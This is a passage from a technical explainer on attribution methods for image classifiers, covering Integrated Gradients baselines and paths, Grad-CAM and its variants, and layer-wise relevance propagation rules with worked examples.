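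To explain why a network chose one class over another, one can use an **example of the other class** as the baseline. The target score should then be the difference between the two classes' scores. But photographs of a bulldog and a boxer also differ in background, lighting and pose, and all these differences can receive attributions. *GANMEX* addresses such one-against-one questions with a generative network, and criticises defaulting to a single-value baseline.

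*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) searches for a baseline input that makes the network's class probabilities as equal as possible. On a small network for handwritten digits, this baseline scored 0.321 in a test that removes highly ranked pixels, where higher is better. An all-zero baseline scored 0.272 and a maximum-distance baseline 0.131. On a larger network for colour images, Gaussian noise did slightly better than Tan's baseline, at 0.451 against 0.445. The test favours Tan's baseline because it replaces the removed pixels with values from that baseline.

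Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels ranked highest with each one. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the team removed pixels by blurring them. They concluded that no baseline was clearly best.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the right baseline is always an image of zeros, because people and models both read pixel values relative to zero. They acknowledge that a black image isn't neutral for the network. The object detector DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for one, and they use those outputs as the reference. But whether zero means black depends on how the software encodes brightness.

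### Why shifting the pixel values can change the attributions

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The weights stayed the same, and only the first layer's biases changed, to cancel the shift $m$:

$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b$$

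The two networks therefore have identical activations, predictions and gradients for every digit, yet Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different heatmaps. In the two-pixel example, the same shift turns the image (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and zero now means white. The zero baseline's attributions change from (0, 1) to (2, 0), which are the white baseline's values in the table. Gradient times input also changed in the digit experiment, but plain gradients did not.

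A black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, gave the same heatmap for both networks because the lowest value had shifted too. Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint hand-drawn cat to the digits and adjusted the biases to cancel it. With either baseline, the heatmap for a digit showed a cat.

Tan replies that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline moves with the data and the zero baseline doesn't. Shifting the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original explanation. If the input and the baseline both move by $m$, the difference between them stays the same. Every point on the line between them also moves by $m$, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as the original network had at the unshifted point. The explanation therefore stays the same for any shift, including the cat. Tan reports that moving the baseline failed for a cross-shaped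 shift, but that can't happen if the network compensates exactly, so the shifts in that experiment probably did not cancel exactly.

The problem therefore comes from defining a baseline by its numerical values. After preprocessing, the pixel values in Tan's digit images ranged from −0.42 to 2.82, so zero was a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. It is safer to define the baseline as an image and preprocess it the same way as the input.

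### Why the straight path produces noisy attributions

The straight line from a black baseline to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of that photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, the line passes through blends of the two. The network probably saw few images like these in training, so its gradients there may be unreliable.

The gradients along the line also don't contribute equally. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the score, it rose quickly among the darkest images and then levelled off. Gradients from the flat part can still add noise.

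Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, suggest that noise also arises because the straight line introduces an object's overall shape and its finest texture at the same rate. Networks are very sensitive to fine detail, so erratic gradients appear from the start and leave speckles in the heatmap. Using more steps doesn't help, because it only measures these erratic gradients more accurately. The completeness check doesn't reveal the problem, because the total attribution depends only on the two ends of the path. A different path with the same ends can divide that total differently among the pixels, so several methods replace the straight line to reduce the noise.

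### Guided, blurred and learned paths

*Guided Integrated Gradients* moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, so it reveals the least important features early and avoids areas where gradients are large and unstable. (Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe the reverse order.) Completeness still holds, but linearity generally doesn't, because the path depends on the model. The attributions for a sum of two models may therefore differ from the sum of their separate attributions.

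Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The intermediate images look more natural than dimmed ones, but Kim and colleagues found that the method's heatmaps tend to emphasise an object's outline.

Other methods keep the path close to the data manifold, the small part of the space of all possible images that contains realistic images. They train a generative model that turns short codes into images, and move from baseline to input through the space of codes. One of them, Manifold Integrated Gradients, follows the shortest path along the learned manifold. With these methods, the explanation depends on the generative model as well as the classifier.

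Kim and colleagues compared these paths with their own on ImageNet. Their measure, DiffID, is the network's average confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are added minus its average confidence as they are removed, and higher scores are better.

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
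| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The manifold path scored no better than the straight line, so more realistic intermediate images were not enough to improve the score. The blur path scored highest, but it starts from a blurred image while the others start from a black one, so its lead could come from the baseline as well as the path.

### Three new versions from 2026

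**Spectral Integrated Gradients**, the method from Kim and colleagues, adds broad structure first and fine detail later. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits the difference between input and baseline into simple patterns $u_iv_i^\top$, each with a strength $\sigma_i$:

$$x-x'=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \gamma(\alpha)=x'+\sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The factor $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 along the path and starts rising earlier for stronger patterns. The method took about 16% longer per image than the straight-line path. Kim and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, pets and flowers with the same three networks. It had the best DiffID in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, but the blur path scored better on ResNet18 for both pets and flowers. In a small trial on text, the ordering brought no benefit.

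The spectral path keeps completeness, implementation invariance and dummy, and it keeps linearity because the path doesn't depend on the model. Kim and colleagues prove that if rotating an image by 90 degrees or reflecting it doesn't change the classifier's output, the heatmap rotates or reflects with the image. This is narrower than the symmetry axiom, which covers any two interchangeable pixels. For example, in a two-by-two image with 1, 1 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, the strongest pattern alone gives the two top pixels values of 1.17 and 0.72. These pixels start and end with equal values but follow different routes, so they can receive different attributions.

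Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines drawn from it. With uniform sampling, this is the same as multiplying each gradient by its position on the line:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Gradients near the original baseline therefore count for less. Kamalov and colleagues prove that this cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to one third. They confirmed this by adding noise to the gradients of a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoid function, each of three variables. For the linear function, the variance fell from 0.0099 to 0.0033. They did not test a trained network.

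The lower variance is of limited use because, for a linear model, the formula also halves every attribution, while the noise's standard deviation falls only to 58% of its original value. The noise is therefore larger relative to the attribution. Halving the ordinary attributions would cut the variance further, to a quarter. The weighting also reduces the influence of the early part of the line, where Sturmfels and colleagues found that the score changed most. The method keeps implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and symmetry but loses completeness, because its attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score along the line.

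Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, replace the baseline image with a baseline prediction in which every class is equally likely. Their method works in three steps:

1. Find the shortest route from the network's actual prediction to the undecided one. The Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, defines "shortest". Taking the square root of each probability turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and the route is an arc between two such points.
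2. Change the image in small steps so that the network's predictions approximately follow this route. Penalties on rough changes prevent speckles.
3. At each step, multiply the gradient of the target score by the change in each pixel, and add up the results.

They compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six ImageNet networks, using MAS-insertion, which checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence as pixels are added. FRInGe beat all ten on five of the six networks. It scored 0.597 on ResNet-18, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.761 against 0.673 on Inception-v3. Blur Integrated Gradients did better on ordinary insertion and deletion scores, perhaps because those tests also blurred the pixels they removed. Without the smoothness penalties, FRInGe's MAS scores were worse, so its gains don't come only from the new distance.

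Completeness holds only for the image that the procedure reaches, and the network may not be fully undecided about that image. Implementation invariance and dummy still hold, because the method uses only the network's outputs and their gradients. Linearity generally fails because the path depends on the model. Symmetry can fail too, since the smoothness penalties affect a pixel differently depending on its neighbours. The method only partly solves the problem with black pixels, because any pixel that stays unchanged along the path still gets zero attribution.

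### A procedure for choosing and reporting

1. Write down the contrast. "Why does this image score higher than a typical training image?" calls for Expected Gradients, and "why a boxer and not a bulldog?" calls for an example of the other class. "What does the fine detail contribute?" calls for a blurred copy.
2. Create each baseline as a real input and put it through the model's usual preprocessing. Record the target score there.
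3. Run at least three baselines with different weaknesses, such as black, white and blurred images, and check completeness for each. If dark areas matter to the model, the white baseline can reveal them.
4. Use the straight path first. If the heatmap is too noisy, try another path from the same baseline, so that any change in the attributions comes from the path alone.
5. Measure how far the attributions move. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of features in two heatmaps and is 1 when the order is identical. Also report how many of the top features stay the same and which attributions change sign.
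6. Publish the baselines and the path with the heatmap, along with the range of each important attribution. In the two-pixel example, $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, and their order reverses between the black and white baselines. A claim that one pixel matters more would therefore have to name the baseline.

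## How to make a Grad-CAM heatmap for a convolutional network

Integrated Gradients gives every pixel its own attribution, which often produces a speckled heatmap. Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer instead, so its heatmaps are coarse but smooth. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, and it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM).

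### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) developed CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, and the linear layer computes every class score from those averages.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the map, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the target score is

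$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so we can swap them:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j),\qquad M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

$M_c(i,j)$ is the value of one cell in the heatmap for class $c$. The average of these values is the score, so CAM divides the score exactly among the cells. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own heatmap. For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" heatmap covered the round upper part and the "palace" heatmap covered the flat lower part.

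The swap works because every cell of a feature map contributes to the score through the same weight. In VGG-16, the feature maps pass through three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so no single weight connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer, and retrained the network on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. VGG's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. The heatmaps also explain the rebuilt network, which may not use the same parts of an image as the original.

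### From class weights to averaged gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild the network. Where CAM uses a class weight, Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of the target score over the feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the score changes, per cell, when every cell of feature map $k$ increases by the same small amount. It can be computed whenever the score is a differentiable function of the feature maps, whatever layers lie between them, so Grad-CAM also works for the log probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question about the image.

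On a CAM network, the two methods agree up to a constant. Differentiating the formula for $S_c$ gives a gradient of $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of map $k$. Averaging over the cells leaves this value unchanged, so $\alpha_k^c=w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is then CAM's heatmap divided by $Z$, and the constant disappears when software rescales the heatmap to a range of colours. (The Grad-CAM paper gives the weights as equal in its main text but includes the constant in its appendix.) The only other difference is the ReLU, which the original CAM did not have.

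### The procedure in order

1. Choose the target score, normally the class's score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that use the probability instead, because it is easier to obtain from a model that someone else supplies. That choice can change the heatmap.
2. Choose a layer, normally the last convolutional layer after its ReLU. Run the image through the network and record the layer's feature maps.
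3. Backpropagate from the target score to that layer and stop there.
4. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
6. Replace negative values with zero.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and draw them over the image.

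Recording the largest value before the rescaling is useful because afterwards a weak heatmap looks as intense as a strong one. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes that people could not see to a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM still drew a clear heatmap over the dog for "boxer". They presented this as robustness to tampering, but it also means that a clear heatmap is not evidence that the network favours the class.

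The heatmap's largest value helps indicate whether the class is in the image at all. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues counted a heatmap as correct if it peaked on the named object, or if the class was absent and the maximum was low enough to rule it out. Grad-CAM was correct 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a rival method.

### Choosing the layer

Each cell in VGG-16's 14-by-14 feature maps corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-by-224-pixel image, and enlarging the heatmap adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this low resolution is why their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles.

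A coarser grid makes matters worse. GoogLeNet's last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of its layers to get a grid of 14 by 14, the error in locating objects fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though classification became less accurate. (Both figures allow five guesses per image.)

Earlier layers have finer grids, but their cells respond to local features that carry little information about the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that VGG-16's heatmaps located objects less accurately the earlier the layer. In a 200-layer ResNet, all the layers in the last group of blocks gave similar heatmaps that correctly picked out a cat or a dog, but layers before that group, where the grid has a different size, did not.

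Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail in another way. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive signals back through ReLUs. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose sharp images hardly change from one class to another, and the heatmap restricts that detail to the region relevant to the chosen class. For "tiger cat", the combined image showed the cat's stripes and ears without the dog beside it.

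### A worked example, and what the ReLU discards

Suppose the chosen layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, listed here from top left to bottom right:

| Feature map | Activations | Gradients | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 2 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 |

The top-left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The bottom-right cell gets 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which the ReLU changes to zero. The other two cells get zero, so the finished heatmap highlights only the top-left cell.

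The ReLU has discarded the bottom-right cell's evidence against the class. In photographs, negative cells often belong to an object of another class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the ReLU raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%, so the ReLU helps with that task. But readers of the heatmap cannot tell a cell that counted against the class from one that had no effect.

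Reversing the sign of every gradient and repeating the remaining steps gives a heatmap of exactly the discarded cells. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted objects should make the network more confident in the class. In the example, this heatmap highlights only the bottom-right cell.

### When averaging gives the wrong sign

The top-left cell's value of +2 is misleading. Map A has a gradient of −1 there, so a stronger activation would lower the score. The activation times the gradient is 4 × (−1) = −4, so setting the activation to zero would raise the score by 4 if the rest of the network is linear. Yet Grad-CAM shows this cell as the only evidence for the class. The average gradient is positive because of the three cells where map A is inactive. Those cells contribute nothing to the score because their activations are zero, but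 their gradients still count fully in the average.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the average:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM applies gradient times input to feature maps instead of pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, each gradient is the weight for that cell, and the HiResCAM values add up to the score minus the bias. In the example, the values are −4 and −1, which add up to −5.

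Averaging the gradient over a feature map changes nothing when the gradient is the same at every cell. This is true of map B, so both methods give its active cell −1. It is also true of every feature map in the last convolutional layer of CAM networks, which include standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at that layer. The choice between them matters for earlier layers and for networks such as VGG-16. HiResCAM has no guarantee for VGG-16 either, because several fully connected layers follow the feature maps.

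Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. They showed 250 pairs of ResNet heatmaps to 42 online workers, who for most classes judged Grad-CAM's heatmaps larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, scoring 31.8 against HiResCAM's 29.1 on the ResNet, where 100 is a perfect match.

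These preferences aren't evidence that Grad-CAM is better, because HiResCAM provably shows how those networks computed their scores. If a network recognised trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap would highlight the tracks and overlap badly with the train. The difference between the two methods can matter in medicine. In examples from a network trained on chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

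### Heat in places that the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network that cannot use part of each image. They trained a VGG-like classifier whose first fully connected layer ignores the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the feature maps. The top five rows still depend on some pixels below their own positions, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the score. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

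They then made 200 images that each contained two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the unseen strip. Half were composites of photographs, and an image generator produced the rest. A correct heatmap would be blank in the strip. They measured the Euclidean norm of the heatmap's values in the strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) as a percentage of the whole heatmap's norm. A uniform heatmap would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images, while HiResCAM scored zero on both.

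HiResCAM had the opposite problem, leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank, including a large area that could affect the score. All these methods draw a cell's value over its own block of pixels, although the cell's activation depends on a much wider region. The edge of a highlighted area therefore doesn't mark the edge of what the network used.

### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM on locating objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

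| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Plain gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM beat CAM on the top-1 measure, which gives the network one guess at the class, but lost on the top-5 measure, which gives it five. The top-1 result reflects the classifier more than the heatmap, because an answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right, and Grad-CAM left the more accurate classifier intact. Of the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM placed the box correctly for about 62% and CAM for about 64%.

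The next experiment tested whether people could tell which class a visualisation was explaining. The researchers chose images that contained two kinds of object and showed 43 online workers visualisations for one of them. The workers named the right object 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation alone. Random guessing between the two objects would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but many visualisations remained hard to read.

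Another 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate network, using only images that both had classified correctly. They saw one visualisation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers could identify the better network fairly well from guided backpropagation alone. Neither study tested plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

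The last main test measured the rank correlation between heatmaps and occlusion maps over 2,510 images. It was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. But a perfect match would score 1, so even the best of these methods ranked image regions very differently from occlusion.

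### The main variants

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights:

| Method | What replaces the averaged gradient | Computation per heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted sum of the positive gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | The class score when the feature map masks the image | One forward pass per feature map |
| LayerCAM | The positive gradient at each cell, without averaging | One forward and one backward pass |
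| Integrated Grad-CAM | Gradients collected along a path from a baseline | A forward and a backward pass per step |
| LIFT-CAM | An approximate Shapley value for the whole feature map | One forward and one backward pass |

**Grad-CAM++** aims to highlight every instance of an object, and all of its parts. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three feature maps of 80 cells, which are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The activations and gradients are 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller features almost vanish from the heatmap. With $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the score before softmax, the Grad-CAM++ weight simplifies to

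$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

In the example, this gives much more even weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. On ImageNet, Chattopadhay and colleagues darkened the parts of each image that the heatmap left out and measured the percentage fall in the network's confidence. The average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas showed that the formula rarely has this equalizing effect in a real network. The gradients in VGG-16 are so small that the second term in the denominator is usually negligible next to the 2. The formula then halves each positive gradient and adds them up, which gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. When they darkened the images in the same way, the network's confidence was 1.27 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.25 times as high with the simpler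 version. Occasionally the denominator came close to zero, which produced coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million. They also found errors in the derivation of the formula.

Dropping negative gradients can worsen the problem with averaging. In the worked example, it raises map A's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 and the top-left cell from 2 to 3. In tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ put more heat in the unseen strip than Grad-CAM did, and its figure on the composites was 28.8%.

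**Score-CAM** weights feature maps without using gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found an image in which the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight marked a region that contributed little to the score. Their method enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The network then scores each masked image, and a softmax turns these scores into weights.

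On 2,000 ImageNet images, the average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM because it scores masked images, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights. Score-CAM's softmax makes every weight positive, so no feature map can count against the class. Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all its cells, and it did only slightly better in the unseen strip, scoring 19.9%. Score-CAM runs the network once for each feature map, so a heatmap for VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, takes more than 500 runs.

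**LayerCAM** sets negative gradients to zero, then multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). In the worked example, this leaves the top-left cell at zero instead of +2. LayerCAM ignores evidence against the class, whereas HiResCAM lets such evidence in one feature map cancel evidence for the class in another. Keeping the location of each gradient makes earlier layers more usable, and LayerCAM can combine their fine detail with the class information in later layers.

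**Integrated Grad-CAM** addresses saturation by integrating Grad-CAM scores along a path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels, instead of computing them only at the input. This takes more computation than Grad-CAM, and the user must choose the baseline and path.

**LIFT-CAM** treats each feature map as a single feature that is either present or set to zero. Jung and Oh (2021) argue in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that a map's weight should be its Shapley value. Calculating exact values for hundreds of maps takes too much computation, so LIFT-CAM approximates them with DeepLIFT. The weights add up to the original score minus the score with every feature map set to zero, and they equal the exact Shapley values when the remaining layers are linear, as in ResNets.

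The heatmap does not have this property. In a ResNet, the Shapley value of map $k$ is $w_k^c$ times the map's average activation. LIFT-CAM then multiplies that value by the activations again to draw the heatmap, so strong activations count twice. CAM's heatmap already divides a ResNet's score exactly among the cells, so there is little reason to use LIFT-CAM there for that purpose. LIFT-CAM makes more sense for a network such as VGG-16, where CAM is unavailable and only a few non-linear layers follow the feature maps.

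Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and still recommend Grad-CAM and its gradient-based relatives as the fastest and most convenient first check. They found no weighting rule that is faithful, gives high resolution, needs little computation and works on any model. Results are hard to compare across papers because they use different layers, thresholds and ways of altering the image. In one shared test on VGG-16, which removed and restored the highlighted pixels, newer methods did not always beat older ones on both measures.

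## How layer-by-layer rules pass relevance back through a network

Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients and stops at a late convolutional layer. Another family of methods continues back to the input and replaces ordinary backpropagation with rules for particular types of layer. These rules can reduce noise, and some make the attributions add up to the target score, but the attributions may then depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

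### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The simplest of these methods change how ReLU handles the backward signal. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the signal back only if its input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, ignores that rule and instead blocks every negative backward signal. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, applies both rules, as Wang and colleagues explain in their review.

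| ReLU's input in the forward pass | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Negative | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution also has to reverse max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. To do this, it records where each maximum was and sends the signal back to that position. Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for networks without max pooling, where deconvolution works poorly.

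Blocking negative signals hides evidence against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. The signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so both methods give $x_2$ zero for every input. But when $x_1$ is 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so both methods break the sensitivity axiom.

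Deconvolution's pixel values are also hard to interpret. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that the method is meant to produce a recognisable pattern, without defining what each pixel's value means. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines each value as a share of the target score.

### Conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation

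Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by setting the relevance of the output unit equal to the target score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, and a unit's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. If every unit passes on exactly as much as it received, the total stays the same in every layer:

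$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input. This property, called conservation, does not determine which pixels matter. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels and giving the whole score to the first pixel both satisfy it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can meet.

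LRP does not need derivatives, so it can handle steps that gradients cannot pass through. Bach and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that detected polygons in small image tiles and included a discontinuous step based on ranking. Relevance was positive around polygons, slightly negative around circles and close to zero in empty areas, even though each training label applied to a whole tile. Another classifier's heatmaps showed positive relevance for blue sky in photographs of aeroplanes, which suggests that the classifier was using the background.

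### The basic, epsilon and gamma rules

Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. Its inputs contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2, so its activation is 4. Suppose its relevance is also 4. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{h}x_{h}w_{hj}+b_j}\,R_j$$

The inputs receive 6 and −2. If the unit has a bias $b_j$, some of the relevance goes to the bias and never reaches the network's input. Some versions leave the bias out of the denominator so that the unit's inputs receive all the relevance.

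In a ReLU network, applying the basic rule to every layer gives gradient times input, provided that biases receive their share of the relevance. Suppose each unit's relevance equals its activation times its gradient $g_j$, as it does at the output. For an active unit, the denominator above equals the activation, so the two cancel and the unit passes $x_iw_{ij}g_j$ to $x_i$. Summing over all the units that $x_i$ feeds gives $x_i$ times its own gradient, so the same relation holds one layer down.

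The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −5.9, the contributions are 6 and −5.9, and the activation is only 0.1. If later layers still give the unit a relevance of 4, its inputs receive 240 and −236. These add up to 4, but a small change in either input would change them greatly.

The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the denominator doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the shares halve to 120 and −118. They now add up to 2, so half the relevance is lost. With the original weights, the loss is about 2%. The epsilon rule therefore mainly suppresses units whose inputs nearly cancel.

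The **gamma rule** stabilises the division by favouring positive weights:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{h}x_{h}\,(w_{hj}+\gamma w_{hj}^+)}\,R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a bias counts as one more weight with an input of 1. With $\gamma=1$, positive weights count double. In the first example, the contributions become 12 and −2, and the shares are 4.8 and −0.8, which still add up to the full relevance of 4.

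The **alpha-beta rule** divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Positive contributions receive $\alpha$ times the unit's relevance and negative ones receive $-\beta$ times it, where $\alpha-\beta=1$. As $\gamma$ grows, the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$.

| Rule | Shares with weights 3 and −2 | Shares with weights 3 and −5.9 |
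|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, −2 | 240, −236 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 5.85, −1.95 | 120, −118 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 4.8, −0.8 | 7.87, −3.87 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 8, −4 | 8, −4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The alpha-beta rule gives the same shares in both columns, so it cannot show that the negative evidence has almost tripled. The rule is stable because it does not account for the balance between positive and negative evidence.

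### Why lower and upper layers need different rules

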